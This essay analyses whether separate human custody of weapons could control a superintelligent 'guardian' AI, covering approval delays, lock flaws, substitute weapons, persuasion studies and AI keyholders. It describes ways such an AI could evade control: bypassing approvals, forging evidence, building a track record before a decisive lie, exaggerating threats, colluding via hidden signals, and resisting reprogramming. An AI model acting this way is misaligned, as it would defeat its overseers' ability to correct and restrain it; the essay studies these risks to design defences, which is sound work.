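Luuk tested some of his reasoning in a simulation where an agent searches 100 dimensions, each representing a hypothesis. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and most scenarios also include many useless ones. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. This probability is 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one. Luuk ran five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each.

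Every test takes the same time whoever runs it, so a more intelligent agent saves time only by avoiding useless tests. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with intelligence β picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. Luuk sets β to 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for the regular agent. The superintelligent agent therefore finds the next useful hypothesis about 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as fast when almost none are useful, but only about 1.7 times as fast when half are. The limit of nine depends on these chosen values and is not an estimate of how much faster a real superintelligence would be than a person.

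Luuk then required approval for ten of the hypotheses that most others depended on. In the digital setting, testing one of these took twenty times as long as an ordinary test. In the physical setting, ordinary tests already took a hundred times as long as digital ones, and approval made a test five times longer still. The average times to finish were:

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
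|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approvals | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, because these agents waste so little time on anything else. In the digital setting, approvals did make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the regular agent. But the regular agent lost more time in absolute terms, 56 units against 41, and the superintelligent agent with approvals finished well before the regular agent without them.

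As a simpler case, suppose one agent needs 90 days to find what it is looking for and a more capable one needs 10, a ratio of 9. If both must also wait 30 days for an approval, they take 120 and 40 days, and the ratio falls to 3. The more capable agent still finishes 80 days earlier. The holders benefit from the extra time, not the smaller ratio, because they now have 40 days instead of 10 to notice that something is wrong.

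All of this assumes that the abler agent waits for the approval. If it could bypass the requirement in two days while the other agent had to wait the full 30, the abler agent would take 12 days and the other 120. The ratio would be 10, higher than with no approval, because the rule would mainly delay the less dangerous agent. Luuk's model cannot produce this result because it treats approvals as delays that intelligence cannot avoid. It therefore supports his claim that delays matter if they cannot be bypassed, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence would be unable to bypass them.

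The model also understates the holders' power because, in it, every approval eventually arrives. Real holders can refuse, and if they do and the lock works, the guardian doesn't get the interceptors at all.

### Flaws, access and time

The premise that every complex system has a flaw is most plausible for large systems. Suppose each component independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that an intruder could use. A system with 1,000 components then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such flaw, while a system with 20 has about a 2% chance. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a lock should be as simple as possible. One simple lock is to keep a drone's battery in another building, because no software flaw can make the drone fly without it.

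The rest of the arrangement is harder to simplify. The holders need computers to read the guardian's evidence, a way to sign requests, and communications that reach the depot from five countries. The guardian must also direct the interceptors after their release. Yudkowsky's idea of chaining weaknesses applies here, because an intruder who can't open the lock may be able to forge the evidence, steal the signing keys or corrupt the machine that displays the request. The holders would have to examine every step from evidence to release, including the people who deliver the batteries.

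A guardian also can't exploit a flaw it can't find or reach. Luuk recommends keeping important knowledge in separate compartments and limiting how often an AI can probe a system. Bostrom doubts that withholding information is a reliable check, because a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little. Luuk answers that inferences about the physical world still have to be tested. This is a good answer for a mechanical lock that raises an alarm after a few wrong attempts, but a weaker one for software, because a guardian that knew or inferred the design could practise on its own copy without alerting anyone.

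The guardian's job makes the problem worse. A system that watches the world for secret laboratories is well placed to learn where the depots are, who works there and which firm supplied the locks. The holders would also be tempted to ask the guardian to check their defences, because it would be the most capable security expert available. They would do better to use people and weaker systems, and accept that they will miss some flaws.

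Current practice gives little reason for confidence in the locks. AI agents already browse the web, use software tools and run code without a person carrying out each step, and Luuk warns that companies face commercial pressure to give agents broad access and to weaken approvals that cause delay. Ordinary security is weak as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that security staff at leading AI companies assumed Chinese intelligence had already penetrated the companies. His account is second-hand and concerns companies that had chosen speed over tighter security. But if human spies can infiltrate the firms building the most powerful AI systems, a guardian's holders would need much better protection than those firms have.

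The holders' time to respond depends on when they notice the attack. In Bostrom's scenario the AI prepares in secret and behaves well until it is ready, so months of delay would help the holders only if they noticed something during that time. An approval rule gives them at least one chance to notice, because the guardian must either make a request they can examine or break the rule, which they might detect.

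Physical work can also slow a theft without slowing a proper release much. Suppose two technicians at the depot fit the batteries by hand, and each battery takes one of them three minutes. Twelve interceptors would be ready in 18 minutes, but all 400 would take ten hours. If the guardian forged an order for the whole stock, somebody would have ten hours to question it. This is an example of what Luuk calls putting "physics in the loop". The safeguard stops working if the holders replace the technicians with robots that the guardian could take over.

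Luuk is right that a bypass depends on the particular system, but this creates a problem for whoever certifies it. Engineers can test a lock against people and existing AI systems, but not against a superintelligence before one exists, and a lock that defeats every weaker attacker may still fail against a stronger one. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky compares AI safety with computer security, where engineers have to expect adversaries to search creatively for any flaw. In his 2008 chapter, he proposed that designers should assume an AI has unlimited power, and that its goals are wrongly designed if it would then hurt people.

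This is a sensible standard for the goals, because it keeps designers from excusing bad goals by assuming the locks will hold. The locks are still worth including, because a guardian's goals may turn out to be worse than its designers believed, and its abilities may be limited enough that the locks might stop it.

### Scarce warheads and common machines

Even perfect locks protect only what is behind them. Nuclear custody had an advantage because making a warhead requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which only large, visible installations could produce. Yudkowsky, in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, contrasts this with AI, whose raw material, computing power, is already everywhere, even in watches and dishwashers. He compares the situation to a world where cars and ships already ran on enriched uranium before anyone thought of the chain reaction.

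He was writing about the materials for building an AI, but much the same is true of the machines an AI would use. The possible means differ a great deal in how easily a guardian could replace them:

| Means | How scarce they are | How a guardian might replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Very scarce | Produce fissile material in a large plant, or seize existing warheads |
| Advanced AI chips | Fairly scarce, with few manufacturers | Use more ordinary computers or better algorithms |
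| Armed drones | Common | Buy, build or take over civilian drones and convert them |
| Factories | Common | Take over or buy an existing one |
| Human labour | Everywhere | Pay, trick or persuade people |

After warheads, chips are the best candidate for custody. Yudkowsky thought that regulators might control a small number of extremely expensive computers, but objected that laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about a treaty between governments. He argues that inspectors would only need to track the great majority of chips, because any secret data centre would then be small compared with the rest. This works when the danger depends on having a large share of the total, but a few hundred hidden drones might be dangerous even if inspectors knew where all the others were.

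Taking over machines would usually be faster than building them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so an AI that could write better control software could make good use of existing machines. It adds that the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more robots there will be to take over. Companies might even put the AI in charge of their fleets, in which case it would not need to take them over.

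Custodians can't withhold human labour from a superintelligence, because they can't take custody of everyone who might agree to help it. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to begin by using people's labour. It could coach them through unfamiliar work by watching through their phones and telling them where each part goes. A guardian with no interceptors could hire a construction crew without telling them what they were building. The custodians could make this harder by controlling the guardian's money and its contacts with the outside world.

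Substitute weapons may still be less effective than the ones kept in separate custody. A converted delivery drone has a shorter range and a smaller load than a purpose-built interceptor, and nobody can convert one into a nuclear weapon. Separate custody is therefore worth having even if it cannot disarm a guardian completely, because it can keep the most destructive weapons from the guardian. It offers less protection if an improvised weapon, such as an engineered virus, would be enough.

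### How quickly a guardian could build replacements

Forecasts of how fast AI-directed industry could grow differ widely. Kokotajlo suggests that companies would buy car factories and convert them to make robots, which use similar materials and components. He considers production a bigger obstacle than teaching the robots what to do. As an upper limit, he thinks a fully automated economy could double every few weeks, or perhaps every few hours, because grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. *The industrial explosion* predicts, partly from a similar biological comparison, that microscopic robots could eventually copy themselves in a few days or weeks.

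*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives a slower forecast, in which converting existing industry takes three to five years and the number of robots then doubles about once a year. For comparison, a comment in the online discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* cites two records of very fast growth in real economies. South Korea's stock of physical capital, such as buildings and machines, grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and China's electricity production by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007.

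| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's upper limit, taking "a few weeks" as three | 3 weeks | About 7 months |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | 1 year | 10 years, after 3 to 5 years of conversion |
| China's electricity production, 2004 to 2007 | 5.2 years | 52 years |
| South Korea's physical capital at its peak | 5.6 years | 56 years |

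The comparison with grass shows only that some complicated objects can be copied quickly. Grass does not have to make computer chips, smelt steel or assemble motors. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* objects to forecasts of self-replicating robot factories on similar grounds. A country can't produce many more robots without more of every component and more mines and transport to supply them, and people have to approve and carry out much of this work. The historical records are not a firm limit either, as the comment that cites them points out, since better technology could make machines much cheaper to produce. A thousandfold expansion seems likely to take between a few months and several decades, a range too wide to help much in designing a lock.

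However, a guardian that wanted to escape its holders would need far less than a thousandfold expansion. To replace 400 interceptors, it might need only one converted factory and a supply of ordinary parts. The slower forecasts are therefore less reassuring than they look, because they estimate how long a whole economy takes to grow. Physical limits still help the holders, because the factory would need materials, electricity, and workers or machines, and inspectors can look for all of these.

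Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, proposes a more useful way to make such estimates. Researchers would choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do and which actuators it has, and then estimate how long it would take to develop that technology. The holders could do this for each substitute a guardian might want and use the results to decide how often to inspect each factory. If the guardian could reprogram civilian drones in an afternoon, the holders would have to keep those drones off any network it could reach, or fit them with simple physical limits on what they could carry. Locks on weapons in Ukraine gave diplomats time, and locks on a guardian's interceptors would give the holders about as much time as the guardian needs to prepare its quickest substitute.

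## Whether keyholders could judge and refuse a superintelligence's requests

If the locks hold and the guardian cannot find a substitute for the destructive means behind them, it has to ask the keyholders for access. Separate custody then works only if enough keyholders can recognize a bad request and will refuse it. To do so, a keyholder needs information that does not come from the guardian, the ability to assess the request, freedom from manipulation, and a position secure enough to withstand the consequences of refusing. A Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983 had the first three, at least in part, and his case helps show what a guardian's keyholders might lack.

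### Petrov's reasons for doubt

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computers displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile, and then warnings of four more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that sunlight on high clouds had triggered it.

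Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so in the first few minutes it would have shown nothing even during a real attack. Petrov was far from certain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

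Accounts differ on what he did next. In the Los Angeles Times article, he told his commander that the system was giving false information, while in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he breached his instructions by not reporting the launches at all. Either way, he did not pass the warning on as genuine. He had no power to launch missiles or veto a launch, so he was a source of information for the keyholders rather than a keyholder himself.

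Petrov's reasons for doubt would be less useful against a guardian. The satellites malfunctioned, and a malfunction sometimes produces an error that an expert can spot. A guardian that wanted to deceive keyholders into releasing interceptors for a bad purpose would know what a real threat looks like and could describe one. It would probably also have a much better record than the Soviet satellites, so keyholders would have less reason to distrust it. Petrov was also only one officer, and nobody knows how many others would have made the same decision.

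### Requests that people cannot follow

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political theory assumes those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental abilities. To test this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate, such as watching for existential risks or checking that states obey a treaty. People could override it and would have to renew its mandate periodically, which makes it close to a guardian AI. Rost assumes it is trying to carry out its mandate, so the problems that follow do not depend on malice.

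The gap in ability between legislators and central bankers is small, so when one check on a central bank is weak, the others still work. Legislators can read the bank's published reasoning, question its governors, and replace them. If the reasoning is obscure, they can still question the governors and see whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the superintelligence's performance for themselves.

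Rost applies six requirements for governing bodies to the imagined system and finds lasting problems with four. Better institutions might solve two of these problems, the pressure to widen the system's mandate and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are that citizens cannot judge reasons they cannot understand, and that they cannot effectively contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are. Rost thinks these last two need new political theory.

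Under separate custody, five keyholders in five countries may provide much less protection than they seem to. If none of them is able to assess a request, they could all fail for the same reason, and adding a sixth person of ordinary ability would not help.

However, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could find the factors of 4,294,967,297 by hand, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 641 × 6,700,417 gives that number. Similarly, keyholders do not have to repeat the guardian's analysis of purchases and electricity use if they can send someone to look inside the building. Inspection works well for checking whether a building contains a banned virus, but less well for checking whether sealing the building is the safest response, because that depends on what would happen if it were left open.

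Rost distinguishes between reasoning people cannot see because they lack the tools and reasoning they could not follow even with full access. Keyholders would probably face both problems, and better tools might solve the first but not the second.

A lock also makes ignorance less dangerous than it is in Rost's examples. Legislators who do not understand a central bank have to act to stop it, whereas a keyholder who does not understand a request only has to withhold consent. But keyholders who refused everything they did not understand would also block the good requests that only a superintelligence could have thought of, which are one of the main reasons for having a guardian.

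Keyholders who cannot follow a request might instead approve it because earlier ones turned out well. Rost sees two difficulties with relying on a track record. The system's actions change the world, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them, and the system might influence the measures by which people judge it. A good record on small requests is also weak evidence about a large one, because a guardian that secretly wants power might make a hundred honest requests for a dozen interceptors and lie only when it asks for enough to overpower everyone else.

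### How persuasive current AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and measured each change of opinion against the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

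The researchers chose 87 human persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

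| Human persuaders | Number | Average change of opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

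Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants seemed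 largely unable to tell which claims were false.

The study does not show how often an AI could win over a trained keyholder. Its experts served as persuaders, and the people being persuaded were paid survey participants with no special training and little to lose by changing their minds. A keyholder would know that the request came from an AI, could demand evidence and would have time to consult colleagues. But the study used models available in 2025 and 2026. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive, and could study each keyholder for years. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but this does not show that knowledgeable people resisted the AI well.

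The study suggests that, as a precaution, keyholders could make the guardian submit its requests on a short form, with a limit on the number of claims and evidence attached to each. This would remove the advantage today's systems get from volume. It would not make them harmless, since the coached debaters changed opinions by almost ten points with short messages.

Waiting might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But they did not measure how much the effect faded in the first few days, and keyholders dealing with a secret laboratory may have less than two days.

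### Persuading several keyholders

Luuk accepts that a superintelligence might manipulate people, but argues that one successful conversation need not give it control of anything dangerous. If an organization separates duties, a technician deceived by the guardian can bring the batteries but cannot sign the release. Luuk would also have organizations verify identities independently, limit how much authority anyone can delegate, and keep auditable records. These are good defences against ordinary fraud, in which someone deceives a single employee.

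A guardian's job, however, includes making its case to every keyholder, so it would not have to look for one weak employee. If the keyholders all rely on its account, one convincing lie could mislead them all. In the calculations for two-person rules, such common causes of failure made extra keyholders almost useless.

The guardian could also send each keyholder a different argument. Suppose that it has the same chance of winning over each of five keyholders and that their decisions are independent:

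| Chance of winning over each keyholder | Chance of release if three must agree | Chance of release if all five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |

A three-of-five rule makes wrongful release less likely than a single keyholder would only if each keyholder is more likely to refuse than to give in. If the guardian can usually persuade a keyholder, the rule makes wrongful release more likely. Requiring all five to agree still reduces the risk, but it also lets any one keyholder block a good request.

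Luuk's argument therefore holds against an attack on one person, but not against a guardian that informs everyone. Some of the same measures would still help. A full record of messages would let keyholders see whether the guardian had told them different stories, and a rule that everyone must receive the same text would make it harder to tailor arguments. Keyholders could also write down their first judgement before discussing a request, so that one persuaded colleague was less likely to sway the rest. However, if the guardian told everyone the same convincing lie, keyholders would need another source of information.

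### The cost of refusing

Petrov's decision embarrassed his superiors by exposing problems in the warning system. According to the National Park Service, he was denied promotions and moved to another post, and he took early retirement. Reporting an attack would have been safer for him. He told the BBC that if he had done so, "nobody would have said a word against it".

A guardian's keyholder would have a similar reason to approve requests. He would share the blame for approving a bad one with the other keyholders and with a system that everyone trusted, but if he refuses a good one, many people may die, and an inquiry will ask why he overruled a superintelligence.

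The researcher Carl Shulman described this pressure on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expected that leaders who ignored a trusted AI's public advice would look much worse to voters if things then went wrong. Shulman saw this as an advantage, because he thought such advice would have improved decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it also means that refusing a request becomes riskier for a keyholder as the guardian's reputation improves.

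Fixed terms, guaranteed pensions and legal immunity for honest refusals would make refusing less risky for keyholders. Secret votes would also help, but they would make it harder to catch a keyholder who had taken a bribe. The organization could also run drills, sending fake requests with deliberate errors so that refusing became a normal part of the job. But people may not be able to invent errors as subtle as a superintelligence's lies, and a keyholder who suspects that a real request is a drill may refuse it.

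Pensions and immunity do not remove the moral pressure to approve a request. Suppose a keyholder thinks there is only a 5% chance that a request is honest. Refusing an honest request would lead to a million deaths, and approving a dishonest one would lead to 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then 50,000 if she refuses and 9,500 if she approves, so she might approve a request that she thinks is almost certainly a lie. The guardian could take advantage of this by exaggerating the threat. Keyholders therefore need a minimum standard of evidence that applies however many lives are supposedly at stake, even though it will sometimes make them refuse an honest request.

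### Facts that people can check for themselves

One remedy is to allow a release only after people have confirmed certain facts without the guardian's help. For example, a treaty could require an inspector to have seen banned equipment in the building. The keyholders would then not need to understand how the guardian found the building. Rost similarly suggests confining a superintelligence's authority to areas where people can judge the results.

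This rule would block action against threats that people cannot observe until it is too late. Confirming a threat also does not show that the guardian's proposed response is right. The guardian might even create the evidence itself, for instance by paying someone to put banned equipment in a building it wanted to attack. Inspectors should therefore find out who bought the equipment as well as whether it is there.

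Sensors that the guardian does not run can provide some of the missing information. Petrov's radar was useful because it worked differently from the satellites, so sunlight on clouds would not have caused false alarms in both. Suppose keyholders think a request has a 50% chance of being honest, and they have a sensor that detects 90% of real laboratories and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless buildings. If the sensor detects a laboratory, the chance that the request is honest rises to about 95%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. But if it cannot yet detect anything, like the radar in the first minutes, the chance stays at 50%. If the guardian can control the readings, they provide no independent evidence.

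The keyholders would have to buy these sensors from firms that do not use the guardian's software, keep them off any network the guardian can reach, and have people read them. Duplicating a worldwide surveillance system would be extremely expensive. A few inspection teams, sent only to the places named in requests, would be cheaper. The teams would work if the keyholders had a day to decide, but probably not if they had less than an hour.

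### AI advisers from different developers

Keyholders could also ask other AI systems to look for mistakes or lies in a request. Shulman suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that rival political groups could each train an AI to make accurate predictions, then examine its internal workings to find out what it treats as true. If the groups' systems gave the same answers, even people who could not check the work would have good reason to believe them. He compared this to scientists of different religions agreeing about when dinosaurs lived. He thought the whole approach depended on whether each group, or someone it trusted, could verify that the AI was honest.

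Agreement between advisers is strong evidence only if they would not make the same mistake. Different developers may train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods, and one may train its system on another's output. The systems could then share blind spots even if none of them intended to deceive. A guardian could also test arguments on copies of similar models to find one that fools this type of system.

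There is some evidence that systems from different developers are not interchangeable. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely among models from four developers. Some made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. But differences in average accuracy do not show whether two models tend to be wrong about the same questions.

Keyholders could test whether a second adviser helps by giving both advisers a large set of past cases with known answers, including some deliberate deceptions. If the two are mostly wrong about the same cases, the second adviser adds very little. Few shared errors would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a superintelligence might find a shared weakness that the test cases missed.

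Choosing how capable the advisers should be is also difficult. A weak adviser may miss the guardian's lies, while one as capable as the guardian would also be dangerous, although less so if it had no key and no actuators. The keyholders might be unable to follow a very capable adviser's reasoning, but the adviser could point them to a simple fact, such as that the suspicious electricity use belongs to the bakery next door. A single honest adviser might expose a lie this way, even if the keyholders did not know beforehand which adviser was honest. A dishonest adviser could misuse the same procedure by raising objections until it was too late to act.

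Keyholders might also come to follow their advisers automatically, which would in effect give the advisers control of the keys. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing offenders. The developer kept the program's workings secret. The court required warnings about its limitations and allowed it to inform a sentence but not determine it. This distinction works if judges can still reach their own conclusions, but it is harder to maintain when the adviser is far more capable than the person it advises.

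### AI systems as keyholders

Designers could openly give the keys to AI systems. An AI keyholder would answer quickly and have no career to lose or family to threaten. Its designers could send it the same request thousands of times with small changes to learn what makes it consent. But a guardian with a copy of the keyholder could run the same tests until it found a request that always worked. It could not rehearse as exactly against a human keyholder.

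AI keyholders could share blind spots just as AI advisers could, and nobody would be left to catch a shared mistake before the release. They could also collude by knowingly approving a request that the rules forbid. They would need a reason to want the forbidden outcome, an expectation that enough others would approve, and a way to coordinate.

Similar training could provide all three. It might give several systems the same unintended goal, and a system might be able to predict what a near-copy of itself would do, so they could act together even if all links between them were cut. The guardian's request also reaches every keyholder and could contain a hidden signal. A simple program could first rewrite each request in a standard form, which would leave less room for signals but would not stop the keyholders from predicting one another.

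Having different developers build the keyholders should make a shared goal and accurate prediction less likely, particularly if the developers don't start from the same model. How much less likely is hard to say, because nobody can yet test superintelligent keyholders. Rost analyzes only one superintelligence and leaves open how well several could check one another, but suggests that any workable arrangement would need such checks.

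Adding AI keyholders to the human ones would be safer than replacing the humans with AIs. If a release needed both a human majority and an AI majority, AI keyholders that colluded with the guardian would remove one barrier, but releasing the interceptors would still require a human majority. However, the AI keyholders could also block good requests, by mistake or on purpose.

### Preventing coups by automated forces

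Soldiers can also stop a coup by refusing to take part, but Forethought warned that robots that replaced them might not refuse. Shulman shared this concern. He told 80,000 Hours that democracies also survive because election losers expect fair treatment and a chance to win later.

Shulman proposed building AI systems that would refuse to join a coup. Rival factions would audit them together, and changing their rules would need broad support, perhaps a supermajority. He compared this to the American practice of having election supervisors from both main parties. He also suggested very rapid court review and perhaps more frequent elections when technology is changing quickly. He added that the systems would have to resist reprogramming as well as refuse illegal orders, because a plotter could otherwise reprogram them to comply.

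This approach relies on the wielder's own motives as the safeguard instead of giving someone else a key. It avoids the delay of asking for consent, but the AI would have to make very difficult judgements. Shulman mentioned constitutional crises in Latin America where the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was divided or backed one of them, and the army decided the outcome by choosing a side. An automated army might face the same choice. If it judged wrongly, its resistance to reprogramming could also prevent a legitimate government from correcting it.

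A k-of-n rule for software changes would leave less to the machines' judgement. The machines would accept a change only with signatures from, for instance, the government, the opposition and the supreme court, so they would not have to decide which side was right. The signatories would still have to understand what each change would do, and an AI might well have written it. They could spend several weeks on a change and consult rival experts, but they could not do this for every order in a battle.
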